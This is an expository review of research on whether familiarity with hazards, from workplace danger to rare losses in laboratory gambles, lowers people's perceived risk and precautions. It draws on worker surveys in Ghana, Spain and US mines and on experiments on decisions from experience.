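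Averaging also hides disagreement between people. For each hazard, Slovic and colleagues correlated the 95 participants' individual ratings of its risk with their ratings of its other characteristics. People who rated a hazard as more familiar tended to see slightly less risk in it, but the average correlation over the 30 hazards was only −0.09, and for nuclear power it was −0.01. Ratings of how well the people exposed know the risk had an average correlation of zero with perceived risk. Even for dread, which had a correlation of 0.68 with risk across hazards, the average correlation within hazards was only 0.19.

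The gap between these two kinds of correlation is central to a long dispute about the paradigm. Sjöberg, who had found only a weak link between worry and perceived risk, argues in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* that the psychometric model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained. He also thinks researchers have measured dread badly and that novelty matters little. The 2013 replication, in which the nine scales explained 82% of the variation in perceived risk, does not necessarily contradict him, because that figure describes differences between the average ratings of 30 hazards. Among people rating the same hazard, the average correlation between dread and perceived risk was 0.19, which corresponds to less than 4% of the variation.

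Slovic and colleagues had explained such low figures before Sjöberg wrote. One person's ratings contain careless errors that averaging reduces, and some people use the ends of a scale freely while others avoid them. If nearly everyone dreads nuclear power, differences in dread can't explain much of the disagreement about its risk, even if dread matters a great deal to each person. They point to a study by Gardner and colleagues (1982), who sought a wide range of opinion about nuclear power. Their 367 respondents included environmentalists, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers, and many of the links seen across hazards also appeared when these people were compared with one another.

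This is a fair defence of dread, which had a modest but visible correlation with perceived risk for many hazards, but it is a much weaker defence of familiarity. Familiarity's correlation across hazards was also only 0.05, and errors in individual ratings can't explain that because averaging had removed most of them. The early data support Sjöberg's view that novelty has little weight.

### A test within one technology

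Researchers can avoid comparing hazards as different as bicycles and reactors by studying a single technology as people learn about it. In the 2000s they could do this with nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, because most of the public knew almost nothing about it. In opinion polls, the few people who said they were familiar with it were more likely to think that its benefits outweighed its risks. Some observers inferred that public support would grow as more people heard about the technology, an idea known as the "familiarity hypothesis".

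The polls could not show whether familiarity with a technology came before a favourable view of it. People who already like new technologies are more likely to read about them, so the favourable view may have come first. The same selection problem arises when frightened workers leave a dangerous job and calm ones stay.

In *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), Dan Kahan and colleagues reported an experiment testing whether learning about nanotechnology is enough to reassure people. They randomly gave some of their American participants a short, balanced account of the technology's possible risks and benefits, and gave the others no such account. On average, those who read the account were no more favourable to nanotechnology than those who did not.

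The information changed opinions in opposite directions. Readers who valued individual freedom and were comfortable with social hierarchy tended to become more favourable, while those with egalitarian and communal values tended to become more worried. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people interpret new information about a risk in line with their values.

Because the account was assigned to readers at random, the experiment gives much better evidence about cause than the polls do. But it tested only the knowledge people gain from a few minutes of reading about nanotechnology, not the experience of working with it safely over time. A technician who has handled nanoparticles for ten years without falling ill might have become less worried, even if reading about them would not have reassured her.

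## Surveys of workers in dangerous jobs

Surveys can compare how new and experienced workers rate the danger of their jobs. If exposure without harm lowers perceived risk, ratings should fall with years on the job. They fell steeply in a Ghanaian survey and barely changed in a Spanish one. Some ratings were higher among more experienced American miners.

### How workers rate their own jobs

*Organizational Safety Climate and Work Experience* (Gyekye and Salminen, 2010) surveyed 320 industrial workers in Ghana. About a third were miners, and the rest worked in sawmills, breweries, and textile and food factories. The workers rated how well words such as "dangerous" and "scary" described their work, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). *Risk self-perception and occupational accidents* (García-Mainar and Montuenga, 2024) used a national survey from 2007 to 2010 in which 13,096 Spanish men rated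 the risk in their current job from 0 to 10. The study matched each man to the fatal accident rate among workers of similar occupation, industry, age, contract and length of service.

| Measure | Under 1 year in the job | Over 15 years in the job |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana: work is "dangerous" (1–5) | 4.00 | 1.57 |
| Ghana: work is "scary" (1–5) | 3.79 | 1.34 |
| Ghana: accidents each worker reported for the past 12 months | 3.15 | 1.10 |
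| Spain: perceived risk (0–10) | 4.31 | 4.04 |
| Spain: fatal accidents per 100,000 workers | 18.4 | 5.5 |

In the Ghanaian figures, the "dangerous" rating falls with experience, as the familiarity claim predicts, but most of the drop comes later than it should if workers were learning from their own accident-free days. The rating fell only from 4.00 to 3.65 between the first year and the next four, then dropped to 2.37 among workers with five to eleven years' service. Something else probably changes at around that point. Gyekye and Salminen observed that senior workers had moved to safer jobs, and often stood in for supervisors and left the riskier tasks to newcomers, so their lower ratings may be accurate.

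Long-serving workers in Ghana also rated their colleagues, supervisors, management and safety programme more highly. Their job satisfaction averaged 4.25 out of 5, compared with 1.92 for first-year workers. Some of them may have been content with the firm and answered favourably throughout.

The published Ghanaian figures also contain inconsistencies. Workers' scores for compliance with safety rules reportedly rose from 10.45 to 21.17, but the scale described in the article has four items worth at most 5 points each, for a maximum of 20. A table of education and experience implies that about 81 workers with basic schooling had worked there for less than a year, while the text gives a total of only 42 first-year workers. The direction of the results may be right, but it would be unwise to rely on their size.

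In Spain, the average rating was the same for the first fifteen years of service and slightly lower after that. García-Mainar and Montuenga used regression to compare men who were alike in age, education, occupation, industry and other respects, including the death rate for workers like them. In that comparison, each extra year in the job was associated with a rating 0.014 points higher, or 0.28 points over twenty years.

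But workers also age as they gain service, and ratings peaked at about age 35 and then declined. If the differences between men of different ages also describe how one man changes, the regression coefficients imply that a man who stays in a job from age 30 to 50 will lower his rating by 0.39 points because of his age and raise it by 0.28 because of his service, a net drop of about 0.1 on a ten-point scale. The difference associated with union membership was far larger, with members rating their jobs 0.8 points riskier than similar non-members did.

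One Spanish result does look like habituation in the safety researchers' sense. Men in groups with higher death rates rated their own jobs as less risky, by 0.065 points for each extra death per 100,000. García-Mainar and Montuenga had predicted this because they expected groups with high exposure to see a given risk as less dangerous. However, each "workgroup" consisted of all Spanish men of the same age range and level of education, most of whom had never worked together. Adding the group's death rate to the regression also doubled the estimated effect of higher education, from −0.50 to −1.02, which suggests that the regression could not cleanly separate the effects of education and the death rate. The result is therefore weak evidence that working with people who face high risks makes someone complacent.

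### When everyone rates the same hazard

Workers' ratings of their own jobs depend on both how dangerous the job is and how the worker judges danger. Researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) avoided this problem by showing the same photographs to 1,232 mineworkers during their compulsory annual safety training. *The Effect of Work Experience on Risk Assessment Skills* (Bellanca, Eiter and colleagues, 2018) reports the results. One photograph showed a crusher platform with its middle rail missing, and another showed pipes and cables lying in front of a workshop entrance. The miners rated the likely severity of an accident, its probability and the overall risk, each from 1 to 5.

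Miners with no more than two years in the industry gave lower ratings of overall risk than most of the others. Severity ratings rose with experience and peaked among miners with 11 to 20 years, while probability ratings did not change significantly. If familiarity lowered risk perception, ratings would have fallen with experience instead.

*Risk Perception with and Without Workers Present in Hazard Recognition Images*, a second analysis of the same miners by Bellanca, Eiter and colleagues, indicates the size of the effect. For the pipes and cables, the odds of giving a higher severity rating were about three times as great for miners with more than 30 years' experience as for newcomers. For a photograph of a worker standing on a bucket, the coefficients imply that the odds were only about 1.3 times as great.

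Bellanca and colleagues suggest that newcomers find it harder to imagine an accident when nobody is in the picture. Veterans could apparently imagine one without seeing a person. This could reflect knowledge gained at work, but the researchers also point out that falls do more harm to older people, who are more likely to have already been injured in one. The two photographs also showed different hazards, so the presence of a person may not explain the whole difference.

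Familiarity with a site had a different effect from general mining experience. Miners who had been at their current site for up to two years rated severity higher than those who had been there longer. Contractors, who usually spend little time at each site, also rated it slightly higher than other miners did (3.15 against 2.96). Bellanca and colleagues think habituation may be one reason, and these differences are the best support in their data for the familiarity claim.

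This support is limited, though. Miners with more than 30 years at one site gave the highest probability ratings, and time at a site made no significant difference to overall risk. The photographs came from a limestone quarry where few of the miners can have worked, so most long-serving miners were not judging hazards they saw every day. The researchers also tested 15 effects on each of three ratings, and with 45 tests they could expect about two significant results by chance even if none of the effects were real.

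In *Investigating the influence of organizational role on perceptions of risk*, Weyman and Clarke (2003) repeated a 1980 study of forestry workers by Olov Östberg, this time with staff at deep coal mines. They asked groups who worked at different distances from the hazard to rate pictures of risky behaviour. The groups largely agreed on which behaviours were riskier than others, but those who worked closest to the hazard saw more risk than those further away. If daily contact dulled people's sense of danger, the closest groups should have given the lowest ratings.

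However, people who work closer to a hazard haven't necessarily been exposed to it for more years. A manager may have spent a decade at the coal face before moving to an office, and may also have reasons to think well of the mine's safety. The result shows that people in regular contact with a hazard can still rate it as more dangerous than their colleagues do, but not how they rated it when they started.

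Skill might explain why studies of different occupations disagree. Bellanca and colleagues contrast their miners with the pilots Hunter studied, who saw less risk when they had more experience and higher qualifications. Hunter's explanation was that pilots cannot separate the danger of a situation from their belief that they could handle it. A missing rail is about equally dangerous however well a miner does his job, so he has less reason to lower his rating as he improves. On this account, veterans should see less danger mainly where they think their skill protects them, and their lower ratings are accurate only to the extent that it does.

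### Whether veterans notice more hazards

People can also underestimate a workplace's danger because they overlook some of its hazards. Eiter, Bellanca and colleagues (2018), in *Recognizing Mine Site Hazards*, tested this with 49 people at a NIOSH laboratory. Participants stood inside a circular screen about ten metres across that showed life-size panoramas of a quarry, and pressed a button when they saw a hazard. The 32 scenes contained 101 hazards, and participants had up to two minutes for each scene. Eye-tracking glasses let the researchers check that participants were looking at the hazard around the time they pressed the button.

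| Group | Average time in mining | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| Safety professionals | 20.3 years | 61% |
| Experienced miners | 13.8 years | 56% |
| Inexperienced miners | 0.6 years | 50% |
| Students | 0.7 years | 47% |

The experienced miners found slightly more hazards than the inexperienced ones, so there is no sign that they had stopped noticing them. But each group had only 11 to 14 people, and a gap of six percentage points could easily be chance. The gap was also surprisingly small given the experienced miners' thirteen additional years in mining. The clear difference was between safety professionals and students. The best individual score was 78%, below the 90% that earlier researchers had treated as the standard for mastery.

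Experience may help even less on building sites. In *Hazard recognition and risk perception in construction*, Perlman, Sacks and Barak (2014) asked 61 people to find the hazards in a typical construction project, using either photographs and documents or a virtual building site. Superintendents with many years' experience missed some of the hazards. How well people did had no apparent correlation with their years of work or hours of safety training. According to Eiter and colleagues, safety directors in that study found more hazards than superintendents or engineering students did.

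The kind of experience seems to matter more than the amount. Another NIOSH analysis, *Identify the Influence of Risk Attitude, Work Experience, and Safety Training* (2020), concluded that miners' attitude to risk and their experience of safety work affected how many hazards they recognised, but training in specific hazards did not. Safety professionals also gave higher ratings than mineworkers in the study by Bellanca and colleagues, averaging 3.54 compared with 2.65 for the overall risk of the missing rail.

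These safety professionals were at least as familiar with mines as the miners were, which means that long contact with a hazard can't be enough by itself to produce low ratings. The professionals may have given higher ratings partly because their job is to look for faults and they hear about other people's accidents as well as their own. People who see danger everywhere may also be more likely to choose safety work. The professionals' ratings don't measure the true risk, and the researchers used them as a reference only because no objective standard existed.

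### The case for accurate learning

Experienced workers who report little danger may be right about their own risk, because new workers have more accidents. Spanish men in their first year in a job died in accidents at more than three times the rate of those with over fifteen years' service. In Ghana, first-year workers reported nearly three times as many accidents as the longest-serving ones. Bellanca and colleagues report that 22 of the 72 miners killed at American metal and nonmetal mines between late 2013 and the end of 2016 were doing work in which they had less than a year's experience. The mining figure is harder to interpret without knowing how much of the work is done by people with so little experience of it.

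Gyekye and Salminen review earlier research and find it consistent, with a few exceptions. In a 1983 study by Keyserling, workers with three to twelve months' experience had more accidents than either newer workers or those with more than a year's experience. Perhaps supervisors watch new workers more closely while they are on probation.

Veterans are safer partly because they have better jobs, not only because of what they have learned. New workers are more likely to be on fixed-term contracts, and in Spain, men on these contracts had a death rate of 13.2 per 100,000, compared with 7.4 for permanent employees. But if a veteran's own risk has fallen by two-thirds, his perceived risk should fall too, whether he is safer because of his skill or because he has a better job.

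The groups of Ghanaian workers who rated the danger lowest also reported the greatest compliance with safety rules and the fewest accidents, so the fall in perceived risk did not seem to make them careless. Workers who want to appear responsible may overstate their compliance and underreport their accidents. But if familiarity had lowered their ratings by making them complacent, we would expect their compliance to fall as well.

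In *Risk Perceptions in Regulation, Tort Liability, and the Market*, the economist Kip Viscusi reports that workers at four large chemical plants put their accident risk at a level equal to the published accident rate. This is more direct evidence of accuracy than his finding that workers in dangerous industries more often call their jobs dangerous, because it compares the size of the workers' estimate with a known figure. However, it concerns ordinary accidents, which are common enough for people to hear about. Viscusi thinks workers probably know less about risks to their health than about immediate dangers, and he says that people generally give no probability to a hazard they have never heard of.

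Viscusi and O'Connor tested learning in an experiment that showed chemical workers alternative warning labels for chemicals and recorded their responses. The labels could change both how risky the workers thought the job was and whether they were willing to do it. According to Viscusi, the effect depended on how much new information a label contained, not just on how high a risk it conveyed.

Someone following Bayes' rule should behave this way. Suppose a worker puts his chance of injury at 10% a year, and is as confident as if he had watched 20 colleagues for a year and seen two of them injured. A new label then gives him information equivalent to watching another 20 colleagues, eight of whom were injured. The combined evidence is ten injuries among 40 workers, so he should raise his estimate to 25%. If the label had contained only what he already knew, his estimate should have stayed at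 10%.

The experiment is good evidence that practitioners can revise their beliefs sensibly when given a clear warning. It is less informative about the familiarity claim, which concerns people who receive no warning for years. A worker could respond correctly to a label and still infer too much from many uneventful shifts.

*Worker Learning and Compensating Differentials* (Viscusi and Moore, 1991) applied the same idea to experience on the job. In its model, workers lower their estimate of the risk after a period without injury and raise it after an injury. Viscusi and Moore predicted that longer-serving workers in dangerous industries would understand the danger better than new recruits, and would therefore give up more of their wages for better injury compensation. Data on when 857 American workers left their jobs in the early 1980s supported the prediction.

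On this reading, time in a dangerous job makes people more aware of its risks. But Viscusi and Moore used death rates for each industry and state and inferred what workers believed from their decisions to quit, without measuring perceived risk directly. Workers might also value injury compensation more as they get older, even if their view of the job doesn't change.

### Rare deaths and older workers

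Veterans could have fewer injuries than newcomers but more serious ones, in which case their confidence would be justified for minor injuries but not fatal ones. The Spanish figures count against a simple version of this idea, since the rate of fatal accidents fell steadily with length of service. García-Mainar and Montuenga calculated rates only for deaths, however, so it is unclear whether the rate of minor accidents fell even faster.

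Men over 55, however, had the highest death rate of any age group, at 10.9 per 100,000, compared with 6.4 among those aged roughly 25 to 40. Yet they gave the lowest ratings of risk, 3.60 against 4.39. This is the closest these surveys come to evidence that experienced workers underestimate the risk of death.

This evidence still falls short of proof. An older man is less likely to survive a bad fall, so his death rate can rise even if his job is no more hazardous. The survey question also asked about the level of "risk or dangerous situations", which covers far more than the risk of death. An older worker could be right that he faces fewer dangerous situations than he used to, but fail to allow for how much worse each one has become for him.

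A worker could hardly learn his job's risk of death from his own record, because at the average Spanish death rate of 8.45 per 100,000 a year, he has about a 99.7% chance of working for 40 years without a fatal accident. In the regression, doubling the death rate from its average raised perceived risk only from 4.19 to 4.25. One might expect this if workers judged risk mostly by things they could see, such as minor injuries.

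### Who is left to answer the questions

The model by Viscusi and Moore also shows why the average rating among veterans is hard to interpret. Suppose that 100 recruits all hold the 10% estimate described above and that it is correct. About ten of them are injured in the first year. Under Bayes' rule, each injured worker raises his estimate to three injuries in 21 worker-years, or 14.3%, while each of the other 90 lowers his to two in 21, or 9.5%. The average is still 10%, even though accident-free experience has reassured most of the workers, because the increase among the injured offsets the decrease among the rest.

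If the ten injured workers then leave, the average estimate in a survey of the remaining 90 will be 9.5%. The drop in the average is small after one year, but it can grow as more injured workers leave. Unlike the veterans in the earlier example of resignations, these 90 have lowered their estimates, but the survey leaves out the ten who raised theirs.

Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. Viscusi and Moore cite earlier studies in which the link between job risk and quitting was similar whether researchers measured risk by industry statistics or by workers' own assessments. So workers who think their job is dangerous are more likely to leave it. Eiter and colleagues cite research by Burke and colleagues in which workers who had been through a near miss were better at perceiving similar dangers. When such people leave, the workforce may become less able to spot hazards as well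 as less afraid of them.

Statistical adjustment can remove some of the other differences between veterans and recruits. In Ghana, Gyekye and Salminen still found an effect of experience after adjusting for age and for whether a worker was a supervisor. But a senior machinist who is not a supervisor may still get a newcomer to clear a blocked saw, and adjusting for supervisor status does not account for this. To remove that difference, researchers would need to record the tasks each person does.

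Above all, researchers testing for habituation would need to question the same workers more than once. The Spanish survey included a question on perceived risk but drew a new sample each year. The American data that Viscusi and Moore used covered the same workers for three years but included no question about how dangerous they thought their jobs were.

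## Laboratory experiments on choices learned from experience

Unlike surveys, laboratory experiments can show how the outcomes a person has experienced shape their later choices, at least when the losses are only points worth a little money.

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) introduces the subject with a vaccine that causes seizures in about 1 child in 14,000. A parent who reads that figure and decides whether to vaccinate is making a decision from description. A doctor may know the same figure, but has also vaccinated many children and probably never seen a seizure. A doctor who relies on those cases is making a decision from experience, which is a choice based on outcomes a person has encountered rather than on stated probabilities. The doctor may then give the seizures less weight than the parent does.

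Researchers call this underweighting of rare events, which means choosing as if a rare outcome were less likely than it is. They say "as if" because they infer the weight from what people choose, usually without asking what they believe.

### Two ways to study experience

Both main designs use two unmarked buttons on a computer screen. In the free-sampling design, a click shows an outcome that doesn't count. Participants click as often as they like, then pick one button for a single draw with real money. In the repeated-choice design, every click counts. Participants see what they won or lost and, in some versions, what the other button would have paid. Repeated choice is closer to working life, where a roofer learns about falls only by going up on roofs.

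In 2003, Greg Barron and Ido Erev studied repeated choices. Hertwig and colleagues reused their problems but let 50 students at the Technion, in Israel, sample the options freely, while another 50 read descriptions of the odds. The table shows how often people chose the gamble in the four problems that also offered a sure outcome.

| Sure outcome | Gamble (otherwise 0) | Read the odds | Free sampling | Repeated choice |
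|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win 3 | 80% chance to win 4 | 36% | 88% | 63% |
| Lose 3 | 80% chance to lose 4 | 72% | 44% | – |
| Win 3 | 10% chance to win 32 | 48% | 20% | 28% |
| Lose 3 | 10% chance to lose 32 | 36% | 72% | 60% |

Only 25 people in each of the first two groups faced each problem, but the differences are large and all are consistent with the samplers underweighting rare outcomes. In the first row, the rare outcome is winning nothing, which has a 20% chance. People who gave it little weight would see the gamble as a nearly certain 4 and prefer it to 3.

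Experience drew people towards gambles whose rare outcome was bad and away from gambles whose rare outcome was good, so it did not make them bolder in general. Hazardous shortcuts at work are mostly gambles with a rare bad outcome, since they nearly always save a little time and very occasionally seriously injure someone.

### A sure loss of 3 or a 10% chance of losing 32

The gamble in the last row loses 0.1 × 32 = 3.2 points on average, so it is slightly worse than the sure loss of 3. Barron and Erev's participants nevertheless chose it in 60% of their 400 choices.

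This mistake added little to participants' losses. Choosing the gamble 240 times would lose an average of 48 points more than always taking the sure loss, which would lose 1,200. To minimize average losses, a person should take the gamble if the chance of the big loss is below 3/32, or 9.4%. Participants who treated a 10% chance as a 9% chance would therefore have gambled every time. The 60% figure shows the direction of the error but is a poor measure of its size.

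Some people may also like to gamble when they face a loss. *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009) reports two other problems from Barron and Erev that help to rule this out. Participants who chose between a sure win of 9 and a 90% chance of winning 10 gambled 56% of the time, but when the same amounts were losses, they gambled only 37% of the time. A taste for gambling over losses would produce the opposite pattern. Underweighting explains both results, because the rare outcome was now a zero, and giving it too little weight would make the gamble more attractive when the amounts were wins and less attractive when they were losses.

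Hertwig and colleagues also knew which outcomes each sampler had seen before choosing. In the problem with the loss of 32, 12 of the 25 samplers saw that loss less often than its odds implied. All 12 chose the gamble, compared with only six of the 13 who saw the loss at least as often as expected. This is close to a direct test of the familiarity claim, since the computer decided at random which draws produced a loss. But samplers decided how many draws to take, and people who stopped early may have been more willing to gamble anyway.

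### Why rare losses count for too little

The simplest explanation is that people look at few outcomes. Samplers in the 2004 experiment took a median of 15 draws, about seven from each button. If each outcome has an independent chance p of being a loss, the chance of seeing no loss in k outcomes is (1 − p)ᵏ, as with a worker's clean record. Erev notes in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* (2024) that most samples will miss the loss whenever k is less than log(0.5)/log(1 − p). The last column below gives the largest sample size that meets this condition.

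| Chance of the loss each time | Missed in 5 outcomes | Missed in 20 | Missed in 100 | Largest sample that usually misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% | 6 |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% | 13 |
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 37% | 68 |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 692 |

Even samples that include the loss tend to understate it. If 1,000 people each press a button 20 times, with a 10% chance of a loss on each press, they should see two losses on average. But Hertwig and colleagues calculate that 392 of them will see one or none, and only 323 will see three or more. The average is still two because a few people see many losses. In the experiment, 78% of the people who sampled saw the rare outcome less often than its odds implied.

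Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that sampling error might fully explain the gap between the choices of people who read the odds and those of people who learn them by sampling. As Barron and Ursino (2013) summarise the objection in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, people who choose from experience have seen too few rare events. If so, they may weigh what they have seen sensibly, and their mistake, if any, is to rely on a small sample.

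But sampling error can't explain the results of repeated choice. Hertwig and Erev, in *The description–experience gap in risky choice* (2009), note that participants still give rare events too little weight after seeing the results of both buttons in each of a hundred rounds. By then, nearly everyone has seen a loss with a 10% chance happen about ten times.

One explanation is that people experience many outcomes but recall only a few of them when they choose. Hertwig and Erev describe a competition in which research teams tried to predict choices in new problems. In all the leading models of choice from experience, a person recalls about five past outcomes of each option and picks the option that did better. For the gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32, this rule predicts that people will gamble whenever none of the five outcomes is a loss, which happens 59% of the time. Barron and Erev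 observed 60%. The close match is partly luck, because the rule fails badly on other problems. For a choice between a 15% chance of losing 20 and a sure loss of 3, it predicts that people will gamble 44% of the time, but Barron and Yechiam's participants gambled 74% of the time.

People might also rely mainly on their latest outcomes, which seldom include a rare one. In the 2004 experiment, the second half of each person's draws predicted 75% of final choices and the first half 59%. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), counted 21 earlier tests, of which ten found this recency effect, nine found no effect of order and two found the opposite. When they reanalysed the raw data, recency appeared only where participants decided for themselves when to stop sampling. Perhaps people stop once the latest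 draws favour one button, in which case those draws would predict the choice even if participants remembered all the draws equally well.

When people choose repeatedly, the effect of a rare loss on their choices weakens and then grows, a pattern researchers call wavy recency. According to Erev, the effect is weakest about three rounds after the loss and strongest 11 to 16 rounds after it. Fading memory alone could not produce this pattern, because the effect would only weaken over time.

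Erev and his colleagues explain the wave by supposing that people do whatever worked best in the most similar past situations, and that they judge similarity partly by the latest run of outcomes. In Erev's example, players choose between a certain zero and a gamble that wins 1 point 90% of the time and otherwise loses 10. By round 64, a player who has just had three wins in a row can look back on about 44 earlier occasions that followed three wins, while a player who has just lost has fewer than five matching occasions. The gamble has about a 60% chance of looking profitable to the player with fewer than five cases, compared with 49.5% for the player with 44.

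This explanation is most relevant to experienced workers. A miner with 20 years underground has thousands of shifts to learn from. But if he thinks only of the few that resembled this morning, with the same seam and weather, his sample is five or ten shifts.

### How large the effect is, and when it disappears

Wulff and colleagues collected raw data from free-sampling experiments, with more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. They compared how often people who had sampled, and people who had read the odds, chose the option that looks better if one underweights the rare event. The average difference was 9.7 percentage points. It was about 20 points when one option was certain and the other risky, and almost nothing when both were risky. (A second measure, based on the predictions of a standard theory of choice, put the average at 13.4 points and left a smaller gap between two risky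 options.)

Many safety decisions resemble the first kind, since a worker can accept a small certain nuisance, such as putting on a harness, to avoid a small chance of something terrible. In those problems the gap also grew as the rare event became rarer. This trend matters for workplace disasters because they are so rare, but "rare" events in the experiments often have odds of 10% or 20%, and nobody can extend the trend to 1 in 100,000 with much confidence. The gap shrank as participants worked through more problems. Bonus payments that depended on their choices made no detectable difference.

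In 36% of the problems they sampled, participants never saw at least one of the possible outcomes. Wulff and colleagues conclude that such sampling error is the largest cause of the gap. It isn't the only cause, because when the researchers looked only at cases where the frequencies participants saw were close to the true odds, a gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data.

However, samplers could weigh rare events correctly and still differ from readers, who often give these events too much weight. Wulff and colleagues list studies that estimated the weights directly, relative to the frequencies participants had seen. Twelve analyses found underweighting and 14 found overweighting. It is well established that people who learn from experience choose as if rare events were rarer than they are, but the evidence that they also discount the rare events they have seen is much weaker,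 at least under free sampling.

Reading the odds first does not provide lasting protection either. In an experiment that Erev describes, participants knew throughout that they were choosing between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. Before they saw any results, 49% chose the gamble. After five rounds with feedback, 65% did. The average loss was the same for both options, so neither choice was a mistake, but a few mostly harmless outcomes had changed how people responded to a risk whose size they already knew.

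*The effect of unpleasant experiences on evaluation and behavior* (2014) reports clear underweighting when people made decisions as they went along, but not when they planned ahead. A climber may therefore weigh the risk of a fall properly when she decides at home to clip on at every anchor, but underweight it if she reconsiders at each one.

### High estimates and risky choices

Safe outcomes may lead people to take more risks because they come to think the danger is smaller. Barron and Yechiam tested this by asking for choices and estimates in the same task. Twenty-four students chose 100 times between a sure loss of 3 and a gamble with a 15% chance of losing 20, which had the same average loss. From round 51, the students also estimated the chance that the gamble would produce the loss in the next round.

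In those later rounds the students estimated the chance of a loss at 27% on average, above the 16% they had seen. At 27%, the gamble would lose an average of 5.4 points a round, so anyone trying to save points should have avoided it, but the students chose it 80% of the time. Of the 24 students, 15 overestimated the chance of a loss while choosing as if they underestimated it, and none did the reverse.

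The students took more risks as they went on, since they must have gambled about 68% of the time in the first half to average 74% overall. They gave no estimates in the first 50 rounds, so their belief may have fallen from an even higher level, rather than staying high while precaution fell. The sequence of outcomes, which was the same for every student, also had ten losses in the first half and only five in the second, so by chance the gamble cost less than the alternative in the half where students gave estimates.

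A second experiment avoided that problem by drawing fresh outcomes for each of 40 students over 400 rounds. The rare outcome again had a 15% chance. In the second half, the students estimated that chance at 22% and still took the gamble 81% of the time. Twenty of the 40 both overestimated the chance and preferred the gamble.

Students who gave higher estimates still gambled less, with a correlation of −0.48. Estimates of small probabilities tend to be too high, partly because a careless answer about a 15% chance has far more room to err upwards than downwards. A high estimate therefore need not mean that the person feels much alarm.

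Barron and Yechiam found that people could become more cautious after a loss even while thinking another loss was less likely. Students in the first experiment thought a loss less likely straight after a loss (18%) than after a harmless round (28%), like gamblers who believe that a bad result has "used up" the bad luck. Yet across all 100 rounds, they gambled less often after a loss (56% of the time) than after a harmless outcome (77%).

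Outside the laboratory, Barron and Yechiam questioned 85 Israeli students in the summer of 2002 about a period with suicide bombings on 71 of 700 days. One group rated how cautious they were on different days and the other rated how likely an attack was, both on scales from 1 to 5. Caution averaged 3.56 on the day after a fatal attack and 2.58 after a day without one. The perceived chance of an attack was lower after a fatal attack (2.21) than after a day without one (3.52). Bombings were almost twice as common on the day after an attack, so the students' caution matched the actual danger better than their stated beliefs did. These ratings were recollections, however, and different students answered the two questions.

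### Whether choices really depart from beliefs

Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, repeated the task in three experiments with 412 people and found the same averages. But they doubt that people were choosing against their beliefs. They think most participants believed they could predict when the next loss would come, although the computer produced losses at random.

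Averaging could produce the apparent contradiction between estimates and choices even if every choice follows from what the participant believes at that moment. Suppose a participant feels safe in eight rounds out of ten and puts the chance of a loss at 10%. In the other two he thinks a loss is due and puts the chance at 90%. If the gamble is worth taking whenever the chance is below 15%, he gambles in those eight rounds and plays safe in the other two. His average estimate is 26% and he gambles 80% of the time, almost exactly like Barron and Yechiam's students.

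The individual data mostly fit this account. In the second and third experiments, the estimates of 77% of participants rose or fell with the number of rounds since the last loss, as they would if people were looking for a pattern. And 83% gambled less in rounds where they had just given a higher estimate. Szollosi and colleagues also paid some participants for accurate estimates. These participants' estimates fell towards 15%, and in the third experiment they gambled more often, which suggests that beliefs influenced choices.

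The students Barron and Yechiam tested gambled less immediately after a loss, while people in the other team's later experiments gambled more for about five rounds and then became warier. The later finding matches the wavy pattern that Erev describes and comes from far more people.

On either account, people can take fewer precautions without lowering their overall estimate of the danger. The accounts differ over what a worker believes when he skips a precaution. If Szollosi and colleagues are right, a roofer could sincerely say in a survey that roofing is very dangerous and still leave his harness in the van, because he doesn't expect to fall this morning. A yearly questionnaire would record his high general estimate but miss his low estimate for today, which determines whether he clips on.

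These results do not necessarily apply to disasters that workers have never experienced. Participants in these experiments overestimated the chance of a loss they had experienced many times. Reactor operators have almost never seen a meltdown, and people who have experienced only harmless outcomes may well underestimate the danger when asked.

### Protective gear, car radios and gentle enforcement

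Workers' use of safety equipment looks much like the choices in these experiments. In *On the difficulty of promoting workers' safety behaviour*, Zohar and Erev (2007) ask why self-preservation isn't enough to make people work safely in routine jobs, where safe conduct depends largely on what supervisors reward and punish. They suggest that people give too little weight to harm that is rare, uncertain, delayed or borne by others. For example, workers feel the discomfort of ear defenders immediately, but the deafness these prevent would take years to develop.

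*Underweighting of rare events in social interactions* (Plonsky, Roth and Erev, 2021) cites that article for the stronger point that, without enforcement, workers often go without protective gear even when they overestimate the risk. If that is right, telling them the true risk could make them even less likely to wear it.

Plonsky and colleagues also describe an everyday case that Yechiam and others reported in 2006. In the late 1990s, most buyers of new cars in Israel paid extra for a radio with a detachable front panel, which made the radio less attractive to thieves. After two weeks, most of these buyers had stopped detaching the panel.

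Accurate learning about theft can't explain such a quick change. By the rule of three, 14 days without a theft rule out only theft rates above about one every five days, which is far more than any car buyer would expect. But two weeks is long enough to learn that carrying a radio panel around is a nuisance. The owners may have judged the risk of theft as they did before and decided that the trouble wasn't worth it. Their behaviour matches the laboratory pattern, in which people accept a precaution when they consider it in advance and drop it after repeated use, but it doesn't show what they believed about the risk.

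If people respond mainly to what usually happens, employers should make the usual result of unsafe work slightly unpleasant. Gentle enforcement does this by replacing rare, severe punishment with mild penalties that come nearly every time. Mild penalties deter more when people learn from experience, though most people who only read about the two systems would expect the severe one to deter more. In a classic experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 80% of participants preferred a sure loss of 5 to a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. At those odds, a worker who breaks a rule 20 times under the severe system has a 98% chance of never being punished and will probably learn that breaking it has no consequences, while under the mild system he would be penalized all 20 times.

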